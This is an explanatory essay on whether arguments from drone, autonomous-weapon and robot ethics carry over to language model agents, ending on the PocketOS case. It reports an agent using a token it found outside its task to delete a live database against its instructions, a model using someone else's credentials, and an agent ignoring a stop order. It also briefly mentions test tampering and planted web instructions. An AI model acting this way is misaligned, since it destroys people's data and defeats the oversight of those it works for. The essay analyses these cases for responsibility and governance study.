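# How well do arguments about drones and robots transfer to language model agents?

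## What were the drone and robot debates about, and what is a language model agent?

Between about 2004 and 2022, philosophers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners developed much of the ethics and policy of artificial intelligence by debating machines that move: drones, autonomous weapons, robots and self-driving cars. They asked who is responsible for the harm such a machine does, how much a person must know and decide to count as controlling it, whether anyone can foresee its behaviour, and how acting from far away affects people's restraint. Lawmakers and researchers now ask the same questions about language model agents. A language model agent is a general-purpose language model connected to tools such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account. It chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal that a person states in words. It has no body, and it mostly writes code, sends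 messages and uses accounts on somebody's behalf.

### Three debates that often pass for one

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle that a human pilot usually flies from a distance, so it is not necessarily autonomous. The Predators and Reapers that the United States flew over Afghanistan could watch an area and identify targets, but a person still made the final decision to fire (Human Rights Watch, *Losing Humanity*, 2012). The objections to drones were therefore about what that person and their government might do. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may use force more readily. Armed drones also made it practical to kill chosen individuals in distant countries, a practice known as targeted killing. And a pilot who safely watches the target on a screen may find killing too easy. But *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) highlighted an essay by the philosopher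 Mark Coeckelbergh, who observed that a drone's cameras also show its operators the people they are about to kill in unprecedented detail. That may make the decision harder for them than for others who fight at long range.

An autonomous weapon, as defined in the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics object to delegating the choice of target to a machine. The definition doesn't require intelligence or learning, and this caused a good deal of confusion, because people who objected to "autonomous weapons" could be talking about very different machines. Since 1980 the US Navy has had the Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but Human Rights Watch classed it as merely automatic. It relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's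 distinction between an automatic machine, which runs through set moves in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, and an autonomous one, which adjusts to what its sensors pick up in open surroundings. Philosophers often meant something much stronger by autonomy. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) was concerned with a future machine that acts for reasons of its own and revises its beliefs from experience. He thought ordinary "fire and forget" missiles raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

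The debate over civilian robots and self-driving cars dealt with harm that nobody intends. Its main questions were who pays after an accident, whether the maker or the owner was at fault, and what moral rules engineers should build in. The best-known puzzle about such rules is whether a car that cannot avoid a crash should protect its passenger or the pedestrians. In a drone strike, by contrast, a person intends to kill a particular target. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon also intends to destroy something, but lets the machine select the target.

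### From office lifts to Geneva

Weapons hardly figure in the paper that gave the responsibility gap its name. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, wrote about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), offered four cases:

- a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground it can cross, and falls into a hole;
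- an office lift that has adapted to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor;
- a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and gives a healthy patient a false alarm;
- an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

Matthias argued that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. The argument included software without a body from the beginning. Matthias mentions missile targeting systems only once, in passing, in the same sentence as the programs that index web pages for search engines.

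Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the question to war. He imagined an aircraft, commanded by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he asked whom a court should try. He found no fair answer and concluded that deploying such a machine would be unethical. Sparrow conceded that most systems at the time still needed some human supervision. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme insisted to him that a human operator would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow did not expect that to last, because combat was getting faster than human reactions, an enemy could jam or attack the communications link a supervisor depends on, and once one country removed the human, every other would have a strong reason to follow.

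In September 2009, Sparrow, Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and Peter Asaro of the New School in New York founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Its *Mission Statement* (2009) covered both drones and autonomous weapons. The founders wanted governments to discuss banning armed autonomous systems and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled ones. At a workshop in Berlin the following year, 21 participants signed a longer text that likewise proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons and restricting remotely operated ones. They added that the absence of a crew gives a vehicle no right to violate another state's sovereignty, which is an objection to drone strikes rather than to autonomy.

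The joint platform was useful because public attention to drones, as Sparrow later wrote in *Robots and Respect*, also drew attention to research on weapons that choose their own targets. But it also blurred the difference between the two issues. A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, credited Human Rights Watch with separating concerns about fully autonomous weapons from concerns about drones, which people had until then conflated.

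On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop selects a target and fires only on a human command. One with a human on the loop selects and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. One with a human out of the loop acts without any human input. Remotely piloted drones fell into the first class.

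Human Rights Watch, however, counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It also doubted the supervision of weapons already in service. The operator of C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to veto the machine, according to the military writer Peter Singer.

Two days after that report, the Department of Defense issued its directive, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American terms do not exactly match the three positions. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop weapons.

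The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, launched in London on 23 April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in November the 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts.

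That meeting, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. Five of the 87 countries present called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many more stressed the need for "meaningful human control" over attacks, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, while the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" human involvement. Meaningful human control means that people must know enough about a system, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* described it as the main point of common ground at the meeting. Agreement on the phrase has not yet produced a treaty. In November 2026 the member states decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported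 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### How a language model agent works

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. Further training makes it good at following instructions and at writing requests for tools in a fixed format. The model itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program passes it text, reads its output, and carries out the actions requested in it.

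Before the agent starts work, the surrounding program assembles the opening text. This text contains standing instructions (what the agent is for and what it must leave alone), a description of each available tool, and the task. The program also holds permissions that determine whether a request runs at once, waits for a person's approval or fails. The rights of the account that the agent uses set a cruder limit. If that account can delete a company's customer records, so can the agent, unless another safeguard prevents it.

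The model then receives the text so far and produces either a request for a tool or a final answer. If it requests a tool, the program checks the permissions, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or money. In most agents, the network does not change during the work, and the growing text serves as its memory. Everything the model receives, including web pages and emails, arrives in that same text, so a sentence that a stranger has planted in a web page can affect the model much as an instruction would.

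Suppose a programmer maintains a calendar application, and one of its automated tests fails. The test checks that February 2100 has 28 days. The programmer types a request to fix the failing leap-year test.

1. The model produces a request to run the tests. The permissions allow this freely, so the program runs them and adds the report to the text: one failure, with a result of 29 where the correct number is 28.
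2. The model produces a request to open the file that calculates the length of each month. The file contains a rule that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year.
3. The model writes a corrected rule, under which a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. Changes to files need approval in this set-up, so the program pauses and shows the programmer the old and new lines. The programmer accepts them.
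4. The model produces another request to run the tests, and this time all of them pass. It then writes a short summary with no further request, and the cycle ends.

Nobody specified these steps in advance. The model could also have made the test pass by rewriting it so that 29 counted as correct.

Three parties shaped the outcome, though none of them wrote the new line of code. The developer is the company that trained the model, and that training influences whether the model tends to repair the rule or tamper with the test. The deployer built the agent on top of the model and runs it. The deployer also wrote the agent's standing instructions, chose its tools and set its default permissions. The user is the programmer, who gave the agent the task and approved the change. These roles often overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and deployers, because they train models and sell coding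 agents built on them. Someone who downloads a model and runs an agent at home is both deployer and user.

People describe the supervision of agents with terms from the weapons debate. A programmer who approves every command is "in the loop". A programmer who lets the agent run but watches its commands, ready to stop it, is "on the loop". A programmer who starts the job in the evening and looks at the result the next morning is "out of the loop". For weapons, these labels refer to one kind of decision, whether to attack. An agent may take hundreds of actions of many kinds in one session, and the person's position can change from one action to the next. In the calendar example, the agent ran the tests without approval but waited for approval before changing the file.

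### The claims

The older debates supply six claims that now recur in arguments about agents.

- If a machine causes harm by acting in a way that nobody could foresee, no person can fairly bear responsibility for the harm.
- A person who approves each action before the machine takes it keeps control of what the machine does.
- People should hand a task to a machine only if they keep enough knowledge of it and influence over it to answer for the result.
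- A machine that chooses its own actions in open surroundings will sometimes act in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict.
- People who act through a machine, far from those they affect and at little risk to themselves, do harm more readily.
- A machine that feels neither fear nor anger may treat people better than a human being in the same position would.

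## How can one tell whether an argument carries over from one technology to another?

Anyone who applies these claims to language model agents is arguing by analogy, reasoning that because two things are alike in some known ways and the first has a further property, the second probably has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for such arguments. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately absurd example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

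The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed starting by asking why the property holds in the first case. The argument is good if the shared features are clearly connected to the property, and if no critical difference breaks that connection in the second case.

British courts have reasoned in much this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift looks more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, so a judge who went by general resemblance would have grouped the cases wrongly.

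The same approach gives a test for claims about drones and robots:

1. State the claim as people made it about the older machine.
2. Find the feature of that machine that makes the claim true.
3. Ask whether language model agents have that feature, or something that does the same work.
4. Look for direct evidence from agents.

The fourth step is necessary because an analogy only gives a reason to take an untested idea seriously. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." People who debated autonomous weapons often had little to experiment on. Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that such weapons "generally do not exist". People use language model agents every day, so arguments about them can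 more often be tested.

A claim holds if agents have the relevant feature and the evidence agrees. It holds in altered form if a different feature of agents supports the same conclusion but changes its terms or its remedy. It fails if the feature is missing and nothing replaces it. A failed claim may still be true of agents, but it would need a new argument. The second step leaves the most room for disagreement, since a claim can depend on several features at once.

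### The analogies for autonomous weapons already fitted badly

Arguments about autonomous weapons also relied on analogies. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, examined how lawyers might compare these weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers or animals used in war. She argued that each comparison misdescribes a legally important trait.

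The choice of comparison can settle a legal question in advance. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If an autonomous weapon counts as a weapon, it is lawful as long as an army can use it while respecting that distinction. If it counts as a combatant, it must draw the distinction itself, which no machine could do at the time. Both sides of the debate over a ban switched between the two comparisons. Supporters treated the machine as a combatant when they argued that it could not obey the law, and as a weapon when they argued that states could ban it, as they had banned blinding lasers. Opponents treated it as a weapon when they argued that armies could use it lawfully, and as a combatant when they argued that it would never act out of anger or fatigue. Crootof admitted doing the same in earlier work.

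The weapon comparison understates how independently the machine acts. States review a new weapon before they field it and assume it will stay the same. A weapon that learns in the field may come to behave in ways the reviewers never examined.

Comparing the machine to a combatant has the opposite fault. Armies control soldiers by training them and threatening to punish them, but military training relies on common sense, which a machine lacks, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a machine. The machine's independence is also less secure than a soldier's, because its owner or a hacker can reprogram it or take direct control.

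Child soldiers, like autonomous weapons, can act unpredictably and may be unable to form the intent that a war crime requires. But the law bans their use in order to protect children, and machines don't need that protection. The ban also means that a commander who uses child soldiers is already guilty of a crime, so there is always somebody to prosecute.

Crootof thought animals were "in many ways" the best comparison for autonomous weapons. Animals act on their own, and armies limit the risk by training them and giving them narrow tasks. Training can fail, though. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but it used its own diesel tanks for the training, so on the battlefield the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, which smelled familiar. The comparison is also little help to lawyers, because there is hardly any law on animals in war. The only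 treaty provision that mentions them bans attaching booby traps to animals or their carcasses.

All four comparisons also suggest that an autonomous weapon is a single physical thing, but it might be a network of sensors and vehicles, or a piece of malware, which, unlike a drone, can copy itself. In a synopsis for Just Security, a website on law and national security, Crootof expected autonomous cyberweapons to flourish long before physical autonomous weapons were widely used.

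Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons need new law, but she also accepted that the best comparison can change with the question. A self-driving truck is a vehicle when a court asks whether speed limits apply to it, but more like a driver or an employee when the court asks who pays after a crash. This is a good reason to test claims one at a time instead of searching for the one thing an agent most resembles. It is also a reason to be wary of arguments that were first made about human soldiers, then applied to weapons, and then to agents. The traits that undermined the comparisons for weapons are ordinary in agents, which choose their own steps, have no body, and work under instructions that their deployer can rewrite at any time.

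### Why people picture AI as a robot

People got their picture of AI from fiction long before much AI existed. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt. Scharre once remarked that the term "autonomous weapon" makes some people imagine a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun, and others the Terminator.

Engineers' vocabulary reinforced the picture of AI as a physical machine. The leading AI textbook of the 1990s defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment "through sensors" and acts on it "through effectors". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) places this definition first among seven from computer science. Software can meet the definition, but the words fit a robot better. When the older debates took shape, the clearest examples of AI that could directly hurt somebody were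 also vehicles and weapons.

The analogy people use for AI directs their attention to particular problems. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI collected 55 analogies for AI and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. "Robot" emphasises physical harm, liability and machines in public spaces. "Software" emphasises bugs and cloud services. "Agent" emphasises the problems of delegating work, such as whether the agent's incentives match the wishes of the person it acts for. Someone who drafts rules with a robot in mind will probably think of a crushed hand before a forged email. The European Parliament had robots in mind in its 2017 resolution on civil liability, and people who argue about catastrophic risk from AI also have favourite analogies.

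Maas distinguished five stages at which an analogy can shape policy:

1. It affects what people invent. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between humans and machines, and Soviet research came to treat computers only as tools to think with.
2. It affects who studies the effects. The comparison between software code and legal text drew legal scholars to the study of code.
3. It affects which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines gained support by stressing the injuries, but this approach worked less well against "killer robots".
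4. It affects which remedies policymakers consider. If AI is a "product", product-safety law seems to fit, although that law can miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.
5. It affects how legislators and courts apply the law. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called them collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Others compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would make copyright infringement harder to show.

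Most of these cases show an analogy and a policy appearing together, which is weak evidence that one caused the other. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that measured how a metaphor affects people's policy preferences. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. A majority of the second group still preferred law and order, but it was smaller than in the first group.

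Maas doubts that lawmakers can drop analogies and simply describe what an agent does. Courts, especially in common-law countries, decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, and governments that would need years to negotiate a new treaty prefer to stretch an existing one. Even a plain definition may affect what lawmakers focus on. Maas points to research which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may turn their attention to future threats. As The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises the position, regulators and courts probably have to compare AI with earlier technologies, but the danger grows as the comparison moves further from the technology itself.

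Single words can also bring in assumptions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) traces failures in agent governance to vocabulary from psychology. For example, if a company says that its model "learns", customers may believe that a single conversation has permanently changed it. Maas recommends asking which features any comparison emphasizes, which it hides, and what follows from hiding them.

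### Six features compared

The older machines differ among themselves, so the middle column gives the usual case.

| Feature | Drones, autonomous weapons and robots | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Almost always, though Matthias's cancer-diagnosis program had none | None; they act through tools and accounts |
| One function | Usually a single kind of task, such as driving or destroying radars | Many kinds of task with the same model |
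| A limited place and time | Fuel, range or a fixed position confines them | Permissions and limits on steps, time or money confine them, if somebody sets these |
| A trained and known operator | Normal in armed forces; a passenger in a self-driving car is not one | Often an untrained member of the public, whom the developer has never met |
| One unit per machine | A factory must build each one, and it can be in only one place | One model can run as thousands of agents at once |
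| Openness to hidden instructions | An enemy can deceive the sensors or hack the software | An ordinary sentence in an email or web page may be enough |

Some of these contrasts are differences of degree. Scharre already worried that a flaw shared by every weapon of one type could make a whole force fail at once. Agents that run on one model also share its flaws, but people can make more agents without building a factory.

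Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used scales from 0 to 5 to compare a Waymo self-driving car with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools. The car scored 4 for autonomy and the model 3, and both scored 4 for the complexity of their goals. The model scored higher only on generality, by 3 to 2. That one-point gap is larger than it looks, because level 2 means a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving, and level 3 means work of quite different kinds. Newer models would probably score higher.

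The car also led by 4 to 3 on efficacy, the power to change the world, partly because the scale ranks physical settings highest. It ranks "mediated" settings, where a person has to act on the system's output, lower. A robot with few powers therefore scores the same as a software system that can make substantial and lasting changes through people. An agent that deletes a company's records fits neither category, because it acts without handling a physical object or relying on a person to carry out its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that tools let a model act more directly, and they say the weightings may need adjusting. Until someone adjusts them, the scale is likely to understate what agents can do.

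### A worked example: how far can the damage go?

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into the target. The American Switchblade 300 can fly for about 15 minutes and 10 kilometres. The Israeli Harop can fly for more than six hours and has a range of 200 kilometres. Someone might argue that such a machine can do only limited harm if it goes wrong, and that its operators know the limit before launch.

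Scharre's idea of damage potential, the amount of damage a failing system could do "before a human operator could take corrective action", helps identify the feature the claim depends on. It depends on how dangerous the task and setting are and how long the failure lasts. In the worst case, an autonomous gun keeps firing at the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. A loitering munition has one warhead and destroys itself when it attacks, so even if nobody can intervene, the harm is limited to one explosion within its range before its fuel or battery runs out. Much can still be uncertain within those limits. According to a 2023 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, autonomous functions in these weapons seem to have made it less clear when and where they will use force.

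An agent's reach depends on its credentials rather than on fuel or range. Its credentials are the account rights already described and any passwords and keys that its deployer or user has given it. Depending on these, the same model may be able to ruin just a test copy of the calendar application, or it may be able to ruin the live version that customers on every continent use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write more generally that one model's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings. An agent's reach can also grow while it works, for instance if it opens a file that contains another password. A time limit stops the agent, but it does not recall emails already sent or stop a program that the agent scheduled to run every night.

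On this reasoning, the claim holds in altered form. An agent still has limits, and a careful deployer can know most of them in advance. But a munition's range is built in, whereas someone has to set an agent's limits and may set them too loosely or forget to set them. Direct evidence would have to come from actual incidents, specifically what the agent's account allowed, how much damage followed, and how long it took someone to revoke the access.

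## Does an agent that acts unforeseeably leave nobody to blame?

The claim that unforeseeable behaviour leaves nobody to blame starts from ordinary machines. If a lorry runs exactly as its manual describes and hits a wall, people blame the driver. If the brakes suddenly fail, the driver had lost control, and people look to the manufacturer instead. Matthias argued that this division breaks down for a machine that goes on learning, because no manual can describe what it will become. Written out, the argument has four steps:

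1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour.
3. So it is unfair to blame either of them for the harm it causes.
4. The machine cannot take the blame itself, so nobody can.

Sparrow reached the same conclusion by elimination. He considered everyone a court might try after his imaginary aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose a wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. The commander launched the aircraft but did not choose the target. Sparrow allowed that an officer is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, but he thought it unfair to hold the officer responsible for a weapon that acts for its own reasons.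 Finally, he ruled out the machine because he thought punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.

Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was "not a realistic option", so society would have to face the gap. Sparrow, by contrast, thought that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so armies should not use the weapon.

Few writers since have wanted to blame the machine itself. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models fail the conditions for moral responsibility because they cannot hold commitments of their own. So if anybody is to blame for what an agent does, it will be a person or an organisation.

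Matthias based the argument on machines that learn while they operate, and the network in most language model agents doesn't. But the second step of the argument still applies, because an agent chooses its own route to a goal and reads unvetted text along the way, so its user cannot list in advance what it will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to such agents, claiming that it is hard to blame any one individual because developers, deployers, users and outsiders all lack complete control.

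"Complete" control is a demanding standard, though, since nobody has it over a dog or a car either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's point as being that the less people can control what a computer does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. On that reading, blame shrinks with control but doesn't vanish until there is no control left.

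### Four kinds of gap

Blame is only one of the things that can go missing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separated four problems:

- In a culpability gap, a machine does harm and nobody deserves blame for it. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with this one.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, because they relied on a machine they do not understand.
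- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation for an official decision, because the officials don't have one.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a machine do not know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the means or the motive to carry them out.

The first three concern answering for something that has already happened. The fourth exists before anything goes wrong, and it can exist even if many people can later be blamed.

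*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the philosopher John Danaher argued that some gaps in responsibility are welcome because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. That might apply to a machine that decides which of two patients gets the only ventilator. It has little bearing on most of what language model agents do, since deleting a file or leaking an email seldom involves a tragic choice.

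### Knowingly taking a risk

Someone who sets off fireworks beside a hay barn can't predict which spark will start a fire, but is still to blame if the barn burns. Several philosophers have given Matthias and Sparrow a similar answer. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible if it does unjust harm. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) bases its answer on one fact, that Sparrow's commander could have chosen not to activate the weapon.

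That last version would put blame on too many people. Anyone who starts a program could have chosen not to, and everybody knows that software sometimes fails. If that were enough, a person who opened a spreadsheet would be to blame for every bug in it. Miller's version is better because it makes blame depend on what people knew or ought to have known about the danger. It allows a middle position, on which blame requires that a person had reason to expect harm of that kind and a reasonable way to prevent it, but not that they foresaw the particular harm.

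Even so, the blame may not match the harm. Leaving a password in the wrong file is usually a small lapse, and it is no worse a lapse if an agent finds the password and uses it to ruin a business. Sometimes a rare failure happens even though everybody took sensible care, and Matthias is right that nobody is culpable in that case.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argued that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when they occur or why they are so bad. Sparrow does give a reason in the case of war, where he thinks that killing people fails to respect them if nobody is answerable for it. That reason is much weaker for a lost database, because the owner mostly wants the data back, or money, and courts can award money without finding anyone blameworthy.

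Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices besides blame, and that some of them remain available when a machine does harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes this as "corrective", or forward-looking, responsibility. This kind of responsibility suits agents well, because a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions the same day. But a plan to prevent further harm doesn't answer Matthias's question of who deserves blame for what has already happened.

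### Sharing the blame, or assigning it in advance

If no one person had enough control to be blamed, perhaps several people together did. In Miller's example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a man digging beside a road, analysts study the drone's video and judge that he is burying a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does a different thing, but they all want the same result and know they need the others to get it. Miller concludes that each is responsible for the death, jointly with the others.

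This works for a drone crew because its members share an aim. The developer, deployer and user of a coding agent do not share one in the same sense. The developer wants to sell access to a model, the deployer wants subscribers, and the user wants a bug fixed. None of them acts in order to delete a database. Miller also allows for joint omissions, which fit this case better, but even these seem to require people who could see themselves as having a common task. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions an alternative from the philosopher Trystan Goetze, vicarious responsibility, in which people who are not at fault for a harm still answer for it because they are morally entangled with whatever caused it. For example, parents pay for a window their child broke. A developer could owe an apology and repairs on this basis without being guilty of anything.

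The remaining reply is that gaps result from how institutions divide up work, so institutions can close them. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) already treated the question as one of policy two years after Matthias's paper, for software "softbots" as well as robots. Miller makes a similar proposal for weapons. An army can create a role whose holder has a duty to check the target and can be held to account for failing to do so. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction too. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he connected closing the gap with tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

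Assigning new duties does not help with harm already done, because people are bound by them only from the day they take them on. It may also create a scapegoat, often the person nearest the machine, if an organisation gives someone a duty without the time, knowledge or authority to carry it out. When the person has all three, though, assigning duties is the only reply that also addresses the active responsibility gap.

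### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

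The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the system kept apart from the one customers use. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for everything else too. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups, which Crane said Railway kept on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. That Saturday, customers came to collect cars from firms that had no record of them.

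Railway later recovered the data, as the company confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. He said that Railway had narrower tokens, but PocketOS's gave access to the whole account. He conceded that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both men had a company to defend, but they agree that the token could do far more than its job required and that nothing made this plain to the person who created it.

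Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can make a decent case from these facts, because Crane, Anthropic and Railway can each truthfully say they did not foresee the deletion. Nobody told the agent to delete anything. Crane says it was under instructions to avoid destructive actions, both in PocketOS's own project rules and in Cursor's standing instructions. He did not know that the token could delete volumes. Anthropic did not know about the file that held the token, and Railway received a command with a valid token, as it would from any customer's program.

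The case weakens once the question is what kind of accident each of them had reason to expect.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | In trials, the model had sometimes found other people's tokens and used them without asking | Train the model further against this, or warn customers more prominently |
| Cursor, the deployer | According to Crane, an agent had kept running commands in December 2025 after a user told it to stop | Block destructive commands in the surrounding program instead of relying on the model to avoid them |
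| PocketOS, the user | It had stored a token where the agent could read it, though Crane did not know the token's full power | Keep the token elsewhere, and keep a recent backup with another company |
| Railway, the host | Customers delete things by accident, so its dashboard gave them 48 hours to undo a deletion | Apply the same delay to commands sent by programs |

Anthropic, the developer, had reported closely similar behavior eleven weeks before the incident at PocketOS. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report published in February, describes a case in which an Anthropic employee asked the model to submit code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The model wasn't logged in, so it searched for a token, found one that it recognized as somebody else's, and used it. Another time, it shut down all of a user's running processes because one appeared to be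 broken.

The same report also contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. In tests based on more than a hundred realistic coding situations, some involving the deletion of data volumes, the model was more careful about destructive actions than its predecessor. Anthropic also disclosed the problem. Sparrow thought a programmer who discloses a risk passes it on to whoever uses the machine. That is plausible for an army with a procurement office, but less so for a small firm that rents the model through another company's product, because the warning is on page 95 of the report.

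Cursor's part is harder to judge, because the evidence comes from an angry customer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would place most of the responsibility on Cursor. It treats the model, the tools and the program that coordinates them as independent parties, and regards the coordinating program as the focal point, representing its designer's intentions. This view has some merit, since only that program has access to both what the model requests and what the tools would do. But Cursor's program could not have determined from the command alone that the volume held the only current copy of a company's records.

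Railway was best placed to prevent the harm, because it had already dealt with this danger for human customers. Abdelwahab explained in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that anyone making a destructive change through the dashboard had to be an administrator and pass a second login check if they had set one up, and that deleted volumes stayed recoverable for two days. None of these protections applied to a program with a token. Railway extended the delay to programs within days of the accident. If it had done so a week earlier, PocketOS would have lost very little from the same mistake. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, read Railway's post as admitting some culpability. Yet Railway was not the developer, deployer or user of the agent, so a search for the culprit among those three would have missed it.

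TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's own decision. Others put some of the blame on Crane. *Empty Pockets*, on The Daily WTF, a site that collects programmers' mistakes, criticized PocketOS for leaving the token in its files.

So four parties each had a modest share of the blame in the PocketOS case, which means there was no culpability gap, though their shares may well add up to less than the harm seems to call for. The case is better described as an active responsibility gap. PocketOS relied on Cursor's safeguards and Railway's backups, Cursor relied at least partly on written instructions to the model, and Railway relied on whoever held a token to know what they were doing.

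Crane also asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." Crane treated this as a confession. But a model asked to account for a disaster produces text that fits the conversation so far, and Live Science warned against reading the apology as understanding. The reply may still help an engineer work out what went wrong, but it doesn't fill the moral accountability gap. Each of the four companies still has to explain its own decisions.

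### When strangers give the orders

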